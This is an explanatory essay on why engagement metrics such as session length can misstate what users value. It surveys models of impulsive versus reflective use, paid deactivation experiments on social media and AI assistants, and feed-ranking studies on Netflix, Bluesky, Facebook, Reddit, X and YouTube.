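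Looking at the distribution of session lengths as well as their average would help in this example, because 11% of sessions end after one item in the version that holds people's interest, and only 4% in the one that is harder to stop using. But swapping p and q leaves that distribution unchanged, since the log records only the total of wanted and unwanted items. If v is 3, a feed with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 gives a utility of 7, and one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 gives a utility of 1. Their session lengths have the same distribution, with an average of five items, so no number of users would be enough to tell them apart.

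### When longer sessions stop being a good sign

Suppose the company can change only p. In the example, each unwanted item adds one to the session length and subtracts one from the utility, so the two always add up to 10. At p = 5/6, the session length reaches 10 and the utility reaches zero. At any higher p, the user quits altogether.

A company that maximises session length will therefore choose the point where the user gains nothing from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any q, v and W, provided the content is worth more than the outside option. As the company raises p, it sees sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly leaves. The researchers liken this user to people who publicly delete their accounts after being among the heaviest users.

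Content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable as well. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p.

| p | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 0.896 | 2.72 | 13.6 | 0 |

Session length and utility now rise together until p reaches 0.5, after which sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. A team that surveyed users during its early A/B tests would correctly find that longer sessions went with happier users. If it then stopped the surveys and relied on session length, it would push p well past 0.5. In general, if v rises by α for each unit of p, making content more moreish helps users at first only if α is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here.

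Sessions can also grow longer without users acting on impulse. If a company replaces a short repair video with a padded series, q might rise to 8/9 while v falls to 1.5. People watch nine items instead of five, but their utility falls from 5 to 4.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging version is worse for users than the best one, it must either be more moreish or hold people for longer with less valuable content. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising session length is close to the best policy.

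Page design also affects how often users click on impulse. If each video preview has an independent 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance of at least one such click is 27% with three previews and 65% with ten. More previews also help users find something they would choose on reflection. If an A/B test finds that sessions are longer with ten previews, it doesn't show which effect caused the increase.

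### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to other algorithms that learn from human behaviour. These algorithms predict what people will do, but their designers usually care about a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. The designers have to infer that state of mind from the behaviour, a step the researchers call inversion.

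They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances only because they know how fast sound travels through water. Without that speed, recording more echoes would not help. Similarly, more click data improves the prediction of clicks, but a company needs a theory of why people click to infer their preferences. Combining several metrics in a weighted score doesn't solve the problem if none of them measures what the company cares about.

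The essay's main evidence is an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. In India, it ranked posts from Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such bias, and the researchers think this is because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts automatically.

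People's survey answers may differ from their behaviour because they hide prejudice when they answer. But in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports the idea that it comes partly from automatic responses.

Experts' behaviour can mislead an algorithm in the same way. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained to predict their verdicts will learn from those they gave when tired as well as the rest.

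### Data that could separate the two cases

A company can ask people how worthwhile a session was. In the first example, accurate answers would average 9 for the version that holds people's interest and 1 for the one that is harder to stop using. Comparing ratings of long and short sessions also helps distinguish the two versions. In the version that holds people's interest, utility equals the number of items, so people rate long sessions more highly than short ones. In the other version, utility averages 1 whatever the session length, because longer sessions contain more unwanted items as well as more wanted ones.

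The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted five items and saw nine, they saw four extra, so p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. But minimising the number of extra items would be a poor goal, because it is zero for someone who never opens the app.

The number of people who visit gives another clue, because some have better things to do than others. Suppose W is 1 for half of the users and 1.5 for the rest. If the company raises p from 0 to 0.8, the second half stop coming. Session length rises from 5 to 9 among those who still visit but falls from 5 to 4.5 on average across all users, a drop the company will miss if it measures only visitors.

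Changing the design can also help. Suppose the company replaces one item in five with a reminder to take a break, which has no value in itself and no appeal to impulse. Sessions still average nine items in the version that holds people's interest, because people who want to stay carry on, but they fall to 6.8 in the version that is harder to stop using. The drawback is that reminders waste the time of people who were enjoying themselves.

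Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. But this assumes that autoplay works by keeping viewers acting on impulse, and we can't confirm that from the viewing figures.

### Estimating value from mixed signals

Surveys reach few users, so researchers have tried to learn more from behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable and estimate how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates it. Their method needs an "anchor", one behaviour whose meaning the company is willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

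In a simplified version, suppose that people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they do with them. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they replied to, a tenth of those must have been unwanted, because

P(press | reply) = P(not valued | reply) × P(press | not valued)

0.002 = 0.1 × 0.02

People often opened a notification to find out what it was before they pressed "See less often", so presses were more common after a click, even though clicking is usually a good sign. In a version of the model that ignored this, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked on was 32%. In the full model, which Milli and her co-authors fitted to three days of data from millions of users, it was 65%, and 93% for a notification the user had replied to.

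These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers assumed that people valued half of the notifications an algorithm had chosen for them and none of those Twitter had sent at random. They also judged the model by whether its results matched their expectations about which behaviours show value. The model can treat an angry reply as a sign of value, as X's ranking did, unless enough people who reply in anger also press "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend checking such a measure against surveys.

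Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. They assume that both impulse and value draw people back to a platform, but that the pull of impulse fades faster. The rate at which a person visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. α₁ and α₂, which depend on what the person saw, are the strengths of the impulsive and reflective pulls, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which those pulls fade. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values in most of the simulations, 2% of the impulsive pull remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the reflective one. Content therefore looks impulsive if it brings people back only for a short time afterwards, and valuable if it still brings them back much later.

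Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both pulls if the model is correct. They tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. When the two pulls faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, so a habit that brings someone back every morning for years would look like value. The researchers cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect the method to be roughly right on average.

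A third method compares choices with ratings. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes that both depend on an item's lasting value and its immediate temptation, but that people give more weight to value when rating an item than when choosing it. Suppose choices give value a weight of 25% and temptation 75%, and ratings do the reverse. A documentary that scores 4 on choices and 8 on ratings must then have a value of 10 and a temptation of 2. A real company would also have to estimate the weights.

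In simulations, this method served users better than ranking by clicks or ratings alone. The researchers also used real film ratings, but had to simulate the clicks. They also show why a platform can't simply recommend whatever is most worthwhile, since users may ignore it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Someone who would otherwise be gambling online benefits more from a fairly good video that they watch than from an excellent one that they ignore.

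### How realistic the model is

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what a person has just seen doesn't affect how much the next item appeals to them. Real feeds adapt to the user, and people tire of them. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which each item is worth less than the one before, and found similar behaviour. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as running down with continued use.

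Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones, so algorithms learn them best. What people see then changes their behaviour, which becomes the next round of training data. If Lerman is right, p could rise over time without anyone at the company intending it. The paper does not test this theory. Such feedback would make session length harder to interpret, because a company would also have to work out how its product had changed people's behaviour.

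Users can also try to train the algorithm. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn into a favourite singer's songs. Suppose she listens to ten songs on average when the singer comes on and four when the music is calm. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep suggesting the singer unless she turns down more than 60% of those suggestions. Turning down that many is worth the effort only for people who look far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, a button that takes a little effort to press and shows strong disinterest makes training the algorithm much easier, so a company could make its logs more informative by offering one.

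The most important assumption is that people forecast well. They need to judge correctly whether opening the app will be worth it, though they don't need to know p and q. Suppose someone using the original version's content believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. They expect a utility of 4 but get −4, in sessions that average 14 items. Because they keep coming back anyway, the problem doesn't show up in the number of visitors.

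People can be good at predicting how much they will like something. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, who had predicted how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Across 551 films, their predictions correlated with their later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. But the study covers only films that people went on to rate, and someone can know how much they will enjoy one film without foreseeing that they will watch three. Experiments that pay people to stop using an app measure such self-control problems more directly.

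### The objection from paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so defenders of revealed preference can accuse them of paternalism. Someone who says they should have read a book may have needed an hour of silly videos, and what they say on reflection may come from guilt or a wish to seem respectable. *The Inversion Problem* concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and Anwar and colleagues avoid saying which self is the true one.

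The best reply is that maximising session length also takes a side. Suppose that items people watch on impulse have some value after all, and call it b. The utility formula becomes

(v − W)/(1 − q) + (b − W)p/(1 − p)

In the version that is harder to stop using, utility is 1 if b is 0, and 5 if b is 1. It reaches 9, the same as in the version that holds people's interest, only if b is 2, which is the value of an item that people chose to watch. So a company that scores the two versions equally is assuming that time people spent because they couldn't stop is worth as much to them as time they chose to spend. The company is making this judgement about what is good for users without asking them. Its design decisions, such as autoplay, also affect p, so it can't claim that it had no part in shaping the behaviour it defers to.

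This reply justifies asking people what they regret, but not letting a company decide what they should regret. Optional controls avoid most of the difficulty. If a platform lets people add break reminders or switch off autoplay, those who want help can have it and everyone else can keep the feed as it is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people add reminders as the company optimises for engagement, which would suggest that longer sessions are making users worse off. Changing everyone's feed to suit a predicted preference is harder to defend, because people who disagree with the prediction may never learn that the company made it.

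## Experiments that pay people to stop using an app

Economists can estimate what an app is worth to someone by offering them money to give it up for a few weeks. If a person turns down $30 to go without the app for a month but accepts $50, that month of use is worth between $30 and $50 to them. Economists use the term "willingness to accept" for the smallest sum a person would take.

This is also revealed preference, because the person makes a real choice with money at stake. But they choose once, in advance, for a whole month, whereas a usage log records a choice each time another video appears. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self would make the month-long choice.

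### Making honest answers pay

People asked to name their price for giving up an app have a reason to exaggerate, as they would when selling a car. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses a standard method to avoid this. Respondents see a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month, and accept or reject each one. The researchers then pick one respondent in 100 and one row of the list at random. If that person accepted the offer in that row, the researchers ask them to deactivate and pay them at the end of the month.

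A respondent does best by telling the truth, because her answers decide whether she takes the offer but don't affect its size. Suppose a month of Instagram is worth $40 to her. If she claims to need $60 and the offer is $50, she misses a gain of $10. If she claims to need only $25 and the offer is $30, she gives up the month for $10 less than it is worth to her.

The reward for telling the truth is small, though. If every offer from $0 to $100 is equally likely, claiming $60 when she would accept $40 costs her an average of $2 if the researchers pick her, and they pick one person in 100. She has no reason to exaggerate, but little reason to think hard about her answer.

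### Four weeks without Facebook

The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. They asked 2,884 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. About 60% would do it for less than $102. The researchers focused on these people and paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate their accounts.

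Leaving the app freed up about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Their self-reported wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

After the four weeks, the researchers asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for another month. The people who had just been away asked for less than the others. They may have missed Facebook less than they expected, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, the price they first gave overstated what Facebook was worth to them after a month without it.

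A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the same experiment as evidence that people value Facebook. It points out that people who had spent the month off Facebook were more likely than those who had stayed on to think that anyone cutting down would miss it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Facebook bums us out, but we’ll pay for it anyway*, was struck that people demanded money to give up something they seemed happier without. These findings don't have to conflict, because people may want to follow the news and keep up with friends even if doing so doesn't make them happier.

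The sums are also less impressive per hour, since $102 for giving up an hour a day for 27 days is less than $4 an hour. People tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it, so these prices probably exceed what users would pay for a subscription. But the main results leave out the 40% who wanted $102 or more, and they may be the people who would lose most by giving up the app.

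### Bonuses and self-set limits

Many people want to use social media less without leaving it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in the spring and summer of 2020. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The advertisements for the study didn't mention phone use, to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

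The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group, a drop of 39%. They therefore preferred $2.50 an hour to the apps for more than a third of their use.

After the bonus ended, participants still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while made people want them less later. Participants predicted this effect accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance and could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early, but they cut down only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit.

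In a separate random assignment, 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people who reached a limit either had to wait for more time or couldn't get any. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but in the last weeks of the study 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their normal use. The limits cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

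The researchers also asked people to choose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. Someone who expected to stop at the right time without a limit would have no reason to pay for one. A person who sets a 30-minute limit in the morning and wants to exceed it at night has made two conflicting choices, and an ordinary usage log records only what happens at night.

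### How the 31% estimate works

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps. In their model, temptation makes people act, at the moment of use, as if each hour were worth γ dollars more than they thought beforehand.

The bonus shows how strongly use responds to money. A payment of $2.50 an hour changed daily use by 56 minutes, so a payment of $2.68 would change it by a full hour. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, then

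γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 per hour

A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring use down to the level people would choose in advance.

Habit makes the long-run effect larger, because giving in to temptation now increases the desire to use the apps later. Let x be daily use in a three-week period and s the stock of habit from earlier periods. The stock changes according to

s (next period) = ρ × (s + x)

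and each unit of s adds λ units of use. The researchers calculate ρ and λ from how quickly the effect of the bonus faded, and get about 0.30 and 1.15. An extra minute a day in one period then leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next. Once habits have fully adjusted, removing temptation would cut use by

24.3 / [1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)] ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

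About half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the model of habit. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have weakened. Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low, since people could get around the limits, and most alternative versions of the model gave higher figures. The study also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. The 16% reduction is more reliable than the 31% because it was measured directly.

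Even if the 31% is right, the loss to each person may be small. Some of the extra minutes are worth almost as much to people as whatever else they would have done, and on average each extra hour costs them half of γ. That comes to

½ × 24.3/60 × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would give up to keep the limits. The wellbeing results were modest too. The bonus improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had no significant effect on wellbeing overall.

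### Leaving alone and leaving together

People with perfect self-control may still use an app they wish didn't exist, because everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. They then asked the same question, but told students to assume that all the other participating students at their university would get similar offers. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to deactivate together.

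The authors' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages for current users:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The user, while other students get similar offers | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participating students, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

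The amounts in the second row are lower than in the first because the apps are less useful when fewer friends are on them. In the third row, the average user would pay to be rid of the app altogether. Users disagree, though, and 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence.

The first and third answers fit together in the case of a student whose answers match the Instagram averages. If her wellbeing is zero when nobody uses Instagram, then it is −$6 when everyone does, including her, because she would pay $6 for everyone to leave. She would need $47 to leave while everyone else stays, so her wellbeing would then be −$53. She stays because −$6 is better than −$53. The $47 is how much worse it is for her to be left out than to join in, and most of it is a loss that Instagram creates.

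She would most like everybody to leave the app, which no user can bring about alone. A usage log can't reveal this preference, because she opens the app every day and may never regret a session. The price she names for quitting can't reveal it either, because she assumes everyone else will stay. Nor can an ordinary A/B test, because it changes the app for some people while the app remains available to everyone.

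A company can increase both use of its app and the amount each user would need to be paid to quit by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X doesn't show them full threads. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out.

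Students might have given these answers because they dislike technology companies or because the questions led them to. The researchers therefore ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can use well without their friends. Students placed a high value on map apps existing, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The researchers had promised to carry out the collective deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. According to a 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence. Doubt that the deactivation would happen therefore probably doesn't explain the low values.

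The TikTok result is less clear than the payments suggest. Although 60% of its users would pay for a collective break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may want their whole campus to take a month off without wanting the app to disappear for good. All the participants were students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other adults' do. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they now have a commercial interest in the idea.

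### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers have begun to use the same method to study chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day, and enforced the breaks by blocking more than thirty assistants.

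Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and the time they spent working did not change significantly. As in the social media experiments, the benefits were limited, with no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing.

Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so few were using it for company. Some reported that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. ChatGPT's records would show that it had answered a question, but not that the user would otherwise have asked a colleague.

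Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker because 76% of that group answered the final survey but only 66% of the one-day group did, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced how they described their social lives.

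People's usual daily time with AI did not predict how much their loneliness fell. Loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become a bigger part of these users' routines.

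## Ranking feeds by what users say they want

Paying people to leave an app shows roughly how much they value the app as a whole, but not which posts they would rather see. A company can ask users that directly, through ratings, surveys and settings, and rank posts by the answers. Netflix collected star ratings for years but came to trust them less than its records of what people watched.

### Why Netflix gave up its stars

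By 2017 Netflix subscribers had given films and programmes five billion star ratings, according to What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings*. That April the company replaced the stars with thumbs up and thumbs down. Its vice president of product, Todd Yellin, saw a big gap between how people rated things and what they watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes his example of a person who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest, but might give three to a silly film and watch silly films more often. The Washington Times (2017) reports his conclusion that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

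On this account, star ratings recorded what people admired. Someone can admire a documentary but not want to watch it after work, so viewing records better predict what that person will watch tonight, though they don't show whether the person was glad to have watched it.

Netflix had tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that they produced 200% more ratings than the stars, or three times as many. Gibson Biddle, a former Netflix product manager, says twice as many. Whether the number doubled or tripled matters because a thumb carries less information than a star rating. If people used all the options equally often, a star rating would carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a thumb would carry 1 bit, so three thumbs would give Netflix more information than one star rating and two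 would give it less. In practice people don't use all five stars equally often, so a star rating carries less than 2.3 bits.

A higher count of ratings also doesn't show that recommendations improved. But with thumbs, subscribers were telling Netflix what to suggest, whereas before they had been acting as critics. In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix told them that a thumbs-up would bring similar suggestions and a thumbs-down would stop the company from suggesting that title.

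### Stated interests on a news app

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the interests that 698 readers of a mobile news app had selected with what they clicked on in the first half of 2026. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Many people select the same popular categories, however, and when Park compared readers' clicks with other readers' lists, the figure was still 62%.

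Park also measured the overlap between each reader's stated interests and the three categories they clicked on most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if someone selects politics, science and health but clicks mostly on politics, crime and celebrities, one of the five categories is on both lists, so the overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

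Some of the mismatch probably comes from the app, where about 65% of clicks came through the headline sections. When people used the category tabs instead, the category they clicked on most had a larger weight in their profile (0.195) than when they used the headlines (0.122). Some of the mismatch also comes from a shortage of data, since the overlap rises to 0.31 among readers with at least ten clicks. A tap on the day's biggest headline is weak evidence that a reader was wrong about their own interests, especially as the app records only that they opened the article.

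### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can test a ranking they fully control. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was reverse-chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of people who post a lot. The researchers surveyed participants weekly about their experience of the feed, but no feed used survey answers to rank posts.

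Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably describes outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, people who had the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

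According to Northwestern, the team designed the diversified feed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, but Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that it made no decisions about content and only limited the influence of extreme users. The feed's lower toxicity shows how much of the toxicity comes from a few accounts only if the ranking didn't take toxicity into account. Otherwise, the team simply built a less toxic feed.

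People with the engagement feed overestimated their network's hostility to the other party. They also misjudged others' tolerance of toxic posts, but accounts conflict on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Kellogg Insight says they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was, perhaps because they had seen so many arguments about them. Brady, quoted in the university's announcement, implies the opposite.

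The feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Small groups do most of the posting and reacting, and an engagement ranking uses their reactions as a guide to what everyone else wants. In this case, the logged behaviour came mostly from people other than those reading the feed.

Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have joined to get away from engagement feeds. The researchers also compared their new feed with an engagement feed they built themselves. A large company's ranking already includes quality scores and survey predictions, so it may be harder to beat.

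### Six months on Facebook, Reddit and X

A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), did use the companies' own rankings as the comparison. The researchers had 9,386 Americans install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, and randomly assigned them to the ordinary feeds or to one of five new rankings. The new rankings ran for up to six months from September 2024. The table gives results for three of the rankings and for all five together.

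| Ranking | Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | Reported experience of the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Adds posts from reliable news sources | −0.044 SD | −0.068 SD |
| Promotes constructive posts and demotes toxic ones | −0.042 SD | No significant effect |
| Adds political posts that defy party stereotypes | No significant effect | −0.064 SD |
| All five together | −0.027 SD | −0.038 SD |

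People who saw more news became slightly less hostile to their opponents but had a slightly worse experience on the feed. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that the added news posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. A company that ranked by satisfaction alone would reject this feed, even though it was one of the two feeds that reduced hostility.

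Across the five rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best available even for keeping people on the site, at least on desktop computers. The extension couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most use takes place, which probably made all the effects smaller. Many people also dropped out, leaving 3,739 responses to the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups.

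### Feeds that people design themselves

Another approach is to let people decide what a feed should contain. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a survey, each person had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't react to those posts more often.

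The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. Their test for the gap was also easy to meet. People qualified if they reacted to low-quality news and had given that kind of post no more than one coin, when the average post received only 1.25.

In interviews, the participants built a news feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, from 15 posts. Their feeds ranked trustworthy sources higher than a feed sorted by total engagement did, and included about as wide a range of political views. But the participants were choosing for someone else and explaining their reasons to a researcher, so their choices show what they thought a good feed should contain, which may differ from what they would open in their own feeds.

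Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reordered people's actual X feeds. They used the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X, and had a language model label the values each post expressed. In simplified form, a post's score is

score = Σ (weight the user gives a value) × (how strongly the post expresses it)

A negative weight on a value moves posts expressing it down the feed. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set the weights with controls and watched their feed change. Participants then saw the new feed beside X's own, without labels, and tried to identify the one based on their values. They could do so, but less reliably when they had combined several values.

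Across 188 reordered feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the new order and X's order was 0.06. This statistic is the share of pairs of posts that both feeds put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.06 means they agreed on about 53% of pairs. Random shuffling would give an average of 0, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the new feeds were good. The recognition task is better evidence, because nobody could recognise their values in a random shuffle, but it doesn't show that people would enjoy the new feeds for a month.

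### Correcting a feed during use

People tend to forget about settings once they have started scrolling. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, that requests corrections from users as they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to create a preference for avoiding them. If it cannot determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it prompts the user. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm learns the preference too.

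Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used Compass, and the others used a version in which they had to write their preferences and start the retraining themselves.

| | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

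A single change among seven people would give an average of 0.14. The prompts didn't make the system feel harder to use, and both versions scored about 84 out of 100 for usability.

The watch-time figures are relevant to Netflix's objection to stated preferences. When the feed included videos people had said they wanted, they watched them, and those videos made up a larger share of watch time than of the feed. But the 15 participants had agreed to test the tool, so they were probably more willing than most people to answer its questions, and the novelty may not have worn off in ten days.

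### What platforms have learned from surveys

Large platforms have been asking such questions for years. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarised in 2024, five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, however, considers the practice "far from pervasive". One platform said its predictions of users' survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation.

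The participants generally believed that ranking partly by quality scores increases long-term retention, even if it lowers engagement somewhat at first. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

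Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a short video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules predicted a match, people agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Combined with the share of matches that each method found, these figures imply that people considered only about 39% of the videos a match. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

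Meta tested the new model on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention improved too, though Meta doesn't say by how much. The old rules were evidently such a poor guide to people's interests that improving them helped both Meta and its users.

Another study by Meta researchers shows how a company can end up choosing questions that serve its own purposes. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a large video platform in 18 countries: whether a video was worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more like it. A model using only behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answers about returning raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two questions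 made no significant difference.

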